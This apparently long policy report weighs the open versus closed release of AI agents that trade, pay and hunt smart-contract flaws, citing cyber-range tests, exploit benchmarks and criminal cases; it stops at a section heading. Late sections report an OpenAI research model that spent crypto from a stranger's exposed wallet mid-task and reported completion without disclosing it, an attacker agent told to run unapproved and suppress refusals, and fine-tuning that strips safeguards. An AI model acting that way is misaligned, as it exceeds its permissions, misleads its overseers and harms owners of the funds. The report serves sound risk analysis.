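# Publishing AI agents that can move money: the case for and against open models and training data

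## What is published when an agent is released, and how does it act on assets?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Developers have built agents that can trade, pay bills, sign cryptocurrency transactions and search for flaws in the software that holds other people's money. Some developers keep these agents on their own servers and sell access. Others publish all or part of them for anyone to download, and people disagree sharply about whether they should. Most of the measured evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where thefts can be valued in money and anyone can read the transactions. The findings apply only partly to banks and brokers, which work differently.

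AI agents that can use money freely are still unusual in ordinary finance. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. Gong expects most such agents to work in the near term as supervised co-pilots within human decision processes. A public blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, does not itself require supervision.

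### The pieces of a release

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, distinguishes the model, the agent and the blockchain, which people often confuse. The model generates candidate actions as text, the agent is the wider system that turns this text into tool calls, and the blockchain settles the resulting payment. A developer who "releases an agent" may therefore publish any of several pieces.

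| Piece | What it is | What a stranger can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | Run the model on private hardware and retrain it; it only produces text until someone connects tools |
| Training data, including trajectories | The material a model learned from; a trajectory is a step-by-step record of an agent's observations, reasoning, tool calls and results | Study what went into the model, or teach a different model the same skill |
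| Harness | The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions | Put another model inside it; read, change or delete its approval rules |
| Tools | Functions that the harness calls, such as one that fetches a price or builds a payment | Use them in an ordinary program with no AI in it |
| Test environments | Simulated tasks, usually with an automatic check for success | Measure any agent, or let one practise and keep its successful runs as training data |

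MolmoWeb, a web agent from the Seattle nonprofit Ai2, looks at screenshots of web pages and then clicks, types and scrolls, according to GeekWire. Each trajectory in its published training data pairs an instruction with the sequence of screenshots and actions that fulfilled it. VentureBeat reports that human annotators used a browser extension to record 30,000 of these trajectories across more than 1,100 websites. A payment agent's trajectory would run from the instruction "pay this invoice" to the confirmation screen.

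Test environments can replace much of that human labour. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a process in which agents attempt tasks inside isolated software containers, and the researchers filter the resulting records and train the next model on what remains. Publishing environments therefore gives others a way to make more data.

Tmax, a family of agents that work at a computer's command line, is a nearly complete release. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the data, the models and the code. The version with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) scores 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, ahead of much larger models from earlier work. Ai2's model page, *TMax 9B*, also offers the agent's recorded attempts and snapshots of the model from throughout training. Anyone with enough computing power and a starting model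 can use this material to retrace the training, change it at any point and check the reported result. The starting model for Tmax 9B is Qwen 3.5 9B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes Qwen's weights but not the full data used to train them.

The weights are the hardest piece to replace because training them is expensive. A missing harness is a small obstacle, since someone who has only the weights can use a published one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and identifies seven whose developers publish the harness, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

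A sensible release does not include the credentials needed to move money. Whoever runs the agent supplies their own, such as a bank login or a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from a cryptocurrency wallet. Downloading a trading agent therefore doesn't give anyone access to other people's funds. To steal with it, a person must still find a flaw to exploit or a victim to deceive.

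### From hosted service to full openness

The most closed form of release is a hosted service, where the developer runs everything and users send requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is one example. When Staufer and colleagues documented it at the end of 2025, it operated a virtual computer on OpenAI's side and asked for the user's approval at sensitive steps such as checkout. They classed 23 of the 30 agents in their index as fully closed, and nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

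Gated access restricts a model to approved users or purposes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that the company offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. By August both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

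An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Baptista and Chen reported that the Chinese company Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model to selected partners, said it would publish the weights after about two weeks of security assessment, and reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Within weeks, Z.ai released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence. After that, identity checks could restrict only customers of Z.ai's own service. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that an open-weight release can leave the data and the development process opaque.

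A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Olmo 3, also from Ai2, meets that standard and adds intermediate snapshots and training logs, as Interconnects' *Olmo 3* sets out. But an agent needs more parts than a model, so Tmax is a closer example of an open agent system. Everything its makers added is fully open, while the model it is built on is open-weight. Many systems mix the categories in this way, and an open harness around a closed model is as common as open weights with secret data.

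### What publication changes for good

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such a release as having "no undo button". OpenAI could take down the official file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they hold.

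The same limit applies to repairs. Suppose a published harness misreads the decimal places in a token's amounts and overpays by a factor of a thousand. The developer of a hosted agent can fix that for every user in an afternoon, but the publisher of a downloadable one can only post a correction and rely on users to install it.

After publishing a model, the developer also can no longer see what people do with it. A hosting company can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a model running on a private machine. The person running the model can also alter it. Filters outside the model are trivial to switch off. Removing refusals that the developer trained into the weights takes a little more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues point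 to thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and conclude that protective training can at best make safeguards more laborious to remove. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licence terms are a weak substitute because publishers struggle to enforce them.

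The permanence also protects users, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy they have downloaded. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. A firm abroad that had built its payments around one of those models would have had to find another.

### One hundred dollars, step by step

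Suppose a user tells an agent to exchange $100 of USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, for ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for blockchains, describes the components that handle a similar instruction, "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap". Uniswap is an exchange made of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules, usually without a person approving each step. The figures below are invented for illustration.

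1. The harness gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model writes a request for the wallet's balance, the harness queries the blockchain, and the answer comes back: 640 USDC. A second request returns the state of the exchange's pool, which holds 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH. Exchanges of this type commonly set the price by keeping the product of the two holdings constant. After a 0.3% fee, $99.70 counts towards the trade, so the agent can expect 1,000 × 99.7 / (2,500,000 + 99.7), or about 0.03988 ETH. No money can move yet, but false data at this point can steer everything that follows.

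2. The model chooses an action: sell 100 USDC, accept no less than 0.03948 ETH (1% below the quote), and give up after ten minutes. In the design that Romandini and colleagues describe, a separate validator checks the plan and can block it. A person can also read the plan here and say no.

3. The model calls a tool that turns the plan into an unsigned transaction. The exchange also needs the owner's permission to collect the USDC, and the owner's wallet must sign that permission. A careful harness requests permission for exactly 100. A careless one grants an unlimited amount, which leaves the other 540 exposed to any flaw in the exchange's contract.

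4. The wallet signs the transaction with the private key. If the wallet keeps the key out of the agent's reach, it can display the transaction and wait for the owner to click, or apply a spending limit. If the harness holds the key, it can sign at once without asking anyone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the plain private-key arrangement a poor fit for autonomous agents, because possession of the key amounts to unilateral control.

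5. The harness sends the signed transaction to the network, where it typically waits in public view. Other traders' programs can read it, buy ETH just ahead of it and sell just after, which pushes the agent's price down towards its 0.03948 minimum. The owner may be able to cancel by sending a replacement with a higher fee, but has only seconds to do so.

6. The network executes the contract. If the price has fallen below the minimum or the deadline has passed, the trade fails and the owner loses only the network fee. Otherwise 100 USDC leaves and the ETH arrives in the same instant. The agent reads the receipt, compares it with the instruction and reports back.

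After the sixth step, no one can reverse the transaction. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts this with an ordinary request to a web service, where an error usually does little harm and the user can try again. Whoever holds the private key can spend the funds, as with cash. The issuer of USDC can freeze coins at a given address, and an exchange can block a withdrawal, but these measures stop further transfers without reversing completed ones.

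A card payment by an agent can be stopped or reversed at more points. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent use a substitute card credential within limits the user has set, and every purchase goes through the card network's authorisation. The issuing bank can decline the purchase at that point, and the cardholder can dispute the charge afterwards and often recover the money. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer, but a wire or instant payment is hard to recover once the recipient has moved the funds. Share trades usually settle a day or more after they are made, and stock exchanges can cancel some trades that are obvious errors.

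These protections have drawbacks. An institution that can reverse a payment can also refuse it. Each extra authorisation also adds delay and cost, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider card networks ill-suited to agents that make many tiny payments.

For a published agent, the location of each safeguard matters most. Whoever runs the agent can remove an approval prompt inside the harness by deleting the code. Checks by a bank, or by a wallet that the agent cannot reconfigure, remain in place however the agent is changed. These checks protect the account's owner but do little for a stranger whose smart contract the agent is probing for flaws.

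### The dispute

In arguments about such releases, a capability is called dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an agent that finds a flaw in a smart contract can report it or drain the contract. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Releasing an agent adds almost no marginal risk if it can only write scam emails that any free chatbot could write, but a good deal if it can find working attacks that no earlier tool could find.

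Auditability is how far people outside the developer can check what a system is, how it was made and what it did. Publication helps most with the first two, because whoever runs a downloaded agent keeps the record of what it did. Auditors look for problems such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain recipient's address. Democratisation means spreading use, development, profit or control to more people. One of these can spread without the others. For example, millions of people may use an agent whose profits go to one firm.

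Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributed both the benefits and the risks of open models to the fact that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang shared an industry letter defending open-weight models. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed the letter, and that Google and OpenAI joined within days although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips on which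 open models run and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The strongest argument for publishing agents is that it would make users less dependent on a few companies. If agents come to handle a large share of payments and trades, and a few companies host all of them, those companies and their governments will decide who may use agents to transact and on what terms. Users cannot inspect the hosted agents that spend their money, and they can lose access to them overnight. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Defenders also need capable agents that they can run on their own confidential code, and a licence or national ban will not deter a determined thief.

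The main argument against open release is that it cannot be undone, whereas a developer who withholds a model can still publish it later. Tests before release cover the model as the developer built it, but an attacker uses a version with the safeguards removed. Theft on a blockchain is also irreversible. On this view, gated access can provide much of the defensive benefit while leaving the developer able to end access.

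The two camps are closer on policy than their quarrel makes them seem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, The Next Web (2026) reported. The two sides still disagree about which capabilities count as dangerous and how much a new release adds to what thieves can already do.

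## How much does an open release add to what thieves and fraudsters can already do?

Fraudsters can already rent a hosted chatbot, buy stolen passwords and hire people to make phone calls, so people who agree on what an agent can do may still disagree about how much harm its release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a procedure for assessing that added harm, adapted from threat analysis in computer security.

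### The marginal-risk test, applied to a telephone scam

In one common fraud, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank, says the account is under attack, and persuades the victim to move savings to a "safe" account that the fraudster controls. Suppose a developer publishes a voice agent good enough to make these calls. The procedure has six steps.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Here it is a small crew with a list of phone numbers, enough money to rent computers and little technical skill.
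2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Crews already make such calls by hand, so the analyst needs to know how much they steal now.
3. Examine existing defences. A bank can hold a suspicious payment or check the recipient's name, and both measures work whether a person or a program made the call. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about email filters, which can catch a scam message whoever wrote it.
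4. Look for evidence of added harm, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline can be the world as it is, or one in which the developer offers the same model only as a hosted service. The analyst must not assume that the hosted service is safe, because users get round its safeguards too.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Banks could hold every first payment to a new recipient for a day. That would give victims time to think again, but it would also delay honest customers who have a deposit to pay.
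6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that victims trust a synthetic voice as readily as a human one.

The result can depend on the baseline chosen in the fourth step, as some invented figures show. Suppose a crew of human callers makes 1,000 calls a day, one call in a thousand succeeds, and each success brings in $4,000, so the crew takes $4,000 a day. With a hosted voice agent, it makes 15,000 calls a day before the provider closes its accounts, which would bring in $60,000 at the same success rate. With a downloaded agent, it makes 20,000 calls, which would bring in $80,000. But the crew also needs bank accounts to receive the money. If banks block those accounts once they have received $50,000 in a day, the crew takes $50,000 with either agent. The open release then adds $46,000 a day compared with human callers, but nothing compared with the hosted service.

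So an open release may add little to this scam where banks effectively police the accounts that receive the money. It could add more where victims pay in cryptocurrency, since anyone can create a new receiving address.

Kapoor and colleagues used their procedure to assess seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised phishing emails described the threat clearly but did not examine whether open models could help scammers get past the protections in email services. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 study of voice-cloning scams discussed openness but barely compared open models with closed ones. Studies with these gaps can still be correct, but they can't show on their own that open models increase the harm.

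Kapoor and colleagues also did their own preliminary analysis of automated searches for software flaws, and judged that open models added little risk. Attackers had long had free tools for this, and the team knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for it. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. The analysis dates from February 2024, when open models were far weaker than they are now.

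As its inventors acknowledge, the procedure has no way to weigh a release's benefits against the added harm, and it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### When small additions add up

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it considered how much they would add to what was already available. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its researchers maximised the models' ability in biology and found that another open-weight model scored at or near the same level. This finding contributed to the decision to publish. The test concerned biological weapons, but a developer could make the same kind of argument about fraud.

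Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls the OpenAI approach a moving target, and notes that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

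Test scores from 2025 show how small gains from successive open releases can add up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several open-weight models on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. DeepSeek's R1, from January, scored 26.7%. Its May update scored 36.0%, August's gpt-oss scored 42.2%, and November's Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, scored 50.5%. The three later models each raised the best earlier score by six to nine points, and together they nearly doubled R1's score. DeepSeek V3.1 came out shortly after gpt-oss but scored only 36.7%, so on this test it added nothing to what existing AI could already do.

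There is also a moral objection. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that this reasoning discourages developers from cooperating to avoid unacceptable risks. The argument about lives is weaker for an agent that endangers savings, but the argument about cooperation applies equally. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could erode gradually, or collapse at once if one company's lapse prompts many others to relax their precautions. It adds that accidents are likely to increase with the number of users, even if rivals already offer something equally risky. For example, a payment agent that sometimes sends the wrong amount does more damage as more people use it.

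A fixed limit would stop the drift, but a developer who keeps to one may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum also says that a moving limit makes "risk creep" more likely.

A publisher deciding whether to release one model needs to compare it with what thieves can already do using available AI (the post-AI baseline), because withholding the model changes little if they can download an equivalent. A government's rules could affect all such releases, so it needs to compare them with what thieves could do before AI (the pre-AI baseline).

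### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Thieves can already use openly available models, and they may also get access to closed ones, which are usually stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at breaking into computer networks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months.

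AISI based the July estimate on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for people with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. The second kind used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

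The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets closed models complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. Two closed models released that spring substantially exceeded the trend.

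In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the dispute over access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model pointless. A joint test the following month by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI suggested that this conclusion was premature. They examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. One part of the test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

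Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. In the institutes' earlier tests, only closed models had completed it. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Five months later, openly available models still trailed restricted ones by about the same time, but they were far more capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model, whose weights had come out in November, with a restricted Anthropic model from June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), both models had the same tools and no internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

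The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, and the model starts inside it. In the Advanced version, the model starts outside with no password and must get in through a website with a deliberate weakness. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, and security reviewers knew of none.

| Range | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
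| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2: step 11 of 32 on average | Claude Opus 4.5: about as far |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3: step 17 on average, completed 1 of 10 attempts | The most capable: step 28.5 on average; the best two completed 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: step 20 of 23 on average, completed 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: step 19 on average, completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro: completed 1 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: completed none, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
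| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: completed none of 12 | Claude Mythos 5: completed none of 12; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded |

There were too few attempts to tell which of the two models is better, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is safer to conclude that both can sometimes take over a small network with ordinary protection.

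Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into cooperating. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), and AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on the Advanced version. Both are less than a skilled human's wages for a day or more of work.

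The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. No staff or automated systems responded to the attack, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the networks did not include cloud services. Breaking into a network is also only one part of stealing money. A thief inside an accountancy firm's network still has to get a payment approved and keep the proceeds, and a bank may stop the transfer even if it has been approved. At a small cryptocurrency business, one stolen private key might be enough. Experiments in which agents attack smart contracts come closer to measuring theft, because the researchers can count how much an attack would steal.

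The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro probably added a good deal to what thieves and fraudsters can do against poorly defended networks. Until November, anyone who wanted to use an AI model this skilled had to get past a closed developer's checks, but now anyone with suitable computers can run one privately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight equivalents of the closed models of late 2026 to appear during 2027. Those closed models include the ones that broke into Zero Energy.

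### Does cryptocurrency open new routes to harm?

The tests measure skill at gaining access, while Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, look at what an agent can do once it controls money on a blockchain. In their running example, an agent is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They argue that giving an agent this kind of control is worse than giving it a bank account, for reasons they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They argue about what could happen and report no experiments. They also discuss blockchain access in general, so they leave open how much each danger depends on publishing the agent.

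Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody may be able to stop what the agent does. No single authority can delete a contract that the agent has placed on a blockchain, so the pyramid scheme could go on attracting victims after the agent has stopped running. This is also true if the agent uses a closed model, but the company hosting that model can cut the agent off before it launches a second scheme. No developer can do that to a downloaded copy. Marino and Juels also describe agents that run on decentralised networks of computers, where there may be no operator to shut them down. Such an agent would need weights it could run there, because an agent that relied on a hosted model would stop working when the provider closed its account.

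Blockchain addresses do not carry their owners' names, so investigators may be unable to trace a fraud to an agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person was responsible. An open release makes tracing harder because criminals can run the model themselves, whereas police can ask a company that hosts a model for a customer's payment details and past requests. But criminals can also hide behind someone else's account with a closed provider. An attack tool that Symantec caught in 2026 was designed to do this.

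Automaticity is the ability of a smart contract to pay out by itself once its conditions are met. Criminals rarely trust one another, so a contract that guarantees payment makes it easier for them to hire help. An agent could use one to offer a reward for a cyberattack. Open weights add less to this danger than to the others, because the contract pays the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. A closed model might refuse to write such a contract, and a user could remove that refusal from an open model, but a competent programmer could write the contract without any AI.

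Publishing the harness and tools also matters because it saves effort. Marino and Juels name several free toolkits that let an agent create a wallet, transfer tokens and set up contracts, such as Coinbase's AgentKit, which works with popular agent software. Withholding the toolkits would not stop agents from doing these things, since Marino and Juels also expect that capable agents could write such tools themselves.

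Thieves and fraudsters who use blockchains still face some controls. Issuers can freeze coins such as USDC, and thieves who want ordinary money often have to go through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Investigators can also use the public ledger to follow funds. Some criminals avoid these controls by using lax exchanges or services that mix many people's coins together. But because the controls apply to the money, they work just as well against a downloaded agent as against a hosted one.

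### What criminals have actually done

Real cases from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of whether any of this is happening. The cases below involve attempted theft, hijacked computing power and a closed model that misbehaved by itself. None proves that an open-weight model stole money.

The clearest criminal case comes from the summer of 2026, when Symantec's researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it the full instructions for an agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. As Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the attackers told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software on the victims' machines. They also told it to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The researchers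 saw what the attackers intended but did not run the instructions or report any losses.

This agent was designed to run on other people's models. It looked for unprotected private servers, which may well run open-weight models, and for companies' paid accounts with commercial providers. The owner of the server or account is therefore also a victim, and pays for the computing. The case supports both sides of the argument over open release, because it shows that criminals are building agents to make money but don't need to download a model to use one anonymously. The attackers had also written instructions meant to stop commercial models from refusing.

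Other reports describe break-ins more than thefts. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that reuse software made for authorised security testing, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. If that software was freely published, the British report describes a case of open agent software helping attackers. The same site lists a Google report on attackers who used groups of AI agents and stolen access to language models. It also lists a report from the security company CrowdStrike on a group linked to China that used agents against more than 200 organisations. The site's summaries mention no stolen money and do not identify the models.

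A closed model took funds without any criminal involved. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes an OpenAI research model that spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet during a coding task. The task required a small network fee, but nobody had given the model a funded wallet. According to FintecDaily's *OpenAI代理在运行中试图偷窃数字钱包* (2026), the model found a wallet whose recovery phrase was already public, considered whether using it was ethical, and concluded that it was acceptable. It then reported the task as complete without saying where the money had come from.

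The coins were worthless tokens on a network that developers use for testing, but the same act on the main Ethereum network would have taken real money. The incident happened on June 26, and OpenAI did not discover it until September 25. Keeping the model closed left OpenAI with a record of the model's reasoning and the ability to add monitoring and restrict internet access, although it did not prevent the incident.

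Nor do these sources document an agent laundering money. Marino and Juels discuss that as something agents could do.

Thefts that use open-weight models are harder to identify than thefts that use closed ones, so a short list like this does not show that such crimes are rare. Companies that host closed models can report the misuse they find, but a thief's private copy produces no such reports. The victim of a phone scam usually can't tell which model was speaking, and a blockchain records the payment but not the software that prepared it. Comparing the number of known cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are.

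## If everyone has the same agent, do attackers or defenders gain more?

When thieves and contract owners can both use an agent that finds flaws in smart contracts, which side gains more depends on how much each earns from a flaw and how fast each can act. Since 2025, three teams have built tools that let agents attack contracts on a private copy of a blockchain, and the teams made different decisions about publishing those tools.

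### Three release decisions

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, a harness that turns a general-purpose language model into an agent that attacks smart contracts. The user names a contract and a point in the blockchain's history. The harness gives the model six tools, including one that fetches the contract's code and one that tests an attack on a copy of the blockchain at that point. If the attack makes no profit, the harness returns feedback on what went wrong and the model tries again, for up to five attempts. A1 reports only attacks that made money in the simulation, which filters out the nonexistent flaws that language models often report.

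A July 2025 draft included a plan to publish A1's code. Zhou then said that the pair had removed the plan because they were "not yet sure whether it's the right move", according to The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025). In a later version of their paper, Gervais and Zhou nevertheless include templates for the model's instructions and an outline of the program that runs it, to help others rebuild the system. Withholding the code creates some work for a capable programmer and is a bigger obstacle to people who could run A1 but could not write it.

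In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a joint project of Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, introduced SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets an hour with each contract in a simulation, and its score is the dollar value of what it takes. The team acknowledged that the benchmark was dual-use but decided to publish it, arguing that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently" and that publication would let developers test their contracts before thieves did. The contracts came out first, and Anthropic's researchers announced the release of the harness in May 2026.

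In February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, which tests defence as well as attack. It draws on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). In one mode the agent looks for flaws, in another it repairs them without breaking the contract, and in a third it drains the contract in a simulation. The release includes the tasks and the software for running them. Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026) explains that it also includes a worked solution to each task, to prove that the task can be solved. Yukseloglu says the project was undertaken because the industry needs to see and influence the risks that AI creates for it. Paradigm also turned the software into an auditing agent that anyone can use, according to its own *Introducing EVMbench*.

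None of these decisions was about releasing a model. If the hosting companies turn a thief away, a published harness is therefore only as useful to that thief as the best open-weight model available.

### How well the agents attack

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 thefts between April 2021 and April 2025. They ran six models twice on each theft, and the 432 runs cost about $335 in total.

| Model inside A1 | Weights | Successful runs | Thefts reproduced at least once, of 36 | Average cost per run |
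|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro | Closed | 54.2% | 23 | $3.59 |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | 43.1% | 19 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 25.0% | 12 | $0.56 |
| Qwen3 MoE | Open | 18.1% | 8 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7% | 10 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 15.3% | 8 | $0.03 |

The Register gave o3-pro's success rate as 88.5%. That figure leaves out the ten thefts that no model managed to reproduce.

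The open-weight models were far cheaper than o3-pro but took much less money. Of the $9.33 million that the models together could have taken, $8.59 million came from a single theft that only the two OpenAI models reproduced. The most valuable attack by an open-weight model took about $92,000.

Scores on the other two benchmarks rose quickly. On SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models up to eight attempts at each of 405 contracts, and together the models exploited 207. Some models might have remembered published accounts of these thefts, so the team also looked only at the 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them, for $4.6 million. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on EVMbench's attack tasks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

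The largest jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested it on 12 contracts from thefts reported after January 1, 2026. It took $35 million, while the next-best Anthropic model took about $20 million. These totals depend heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money. In the earlier SCONE-bench test, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money taken from recent targets. But Mythos Preview was also the only model to exploit all 12 contracts.

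Cheng and colleagues expected models at that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six months later. It did about as well as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks, though that result may not hold for smart contracts.

### Leaked answers, and the gap between finding and stealing

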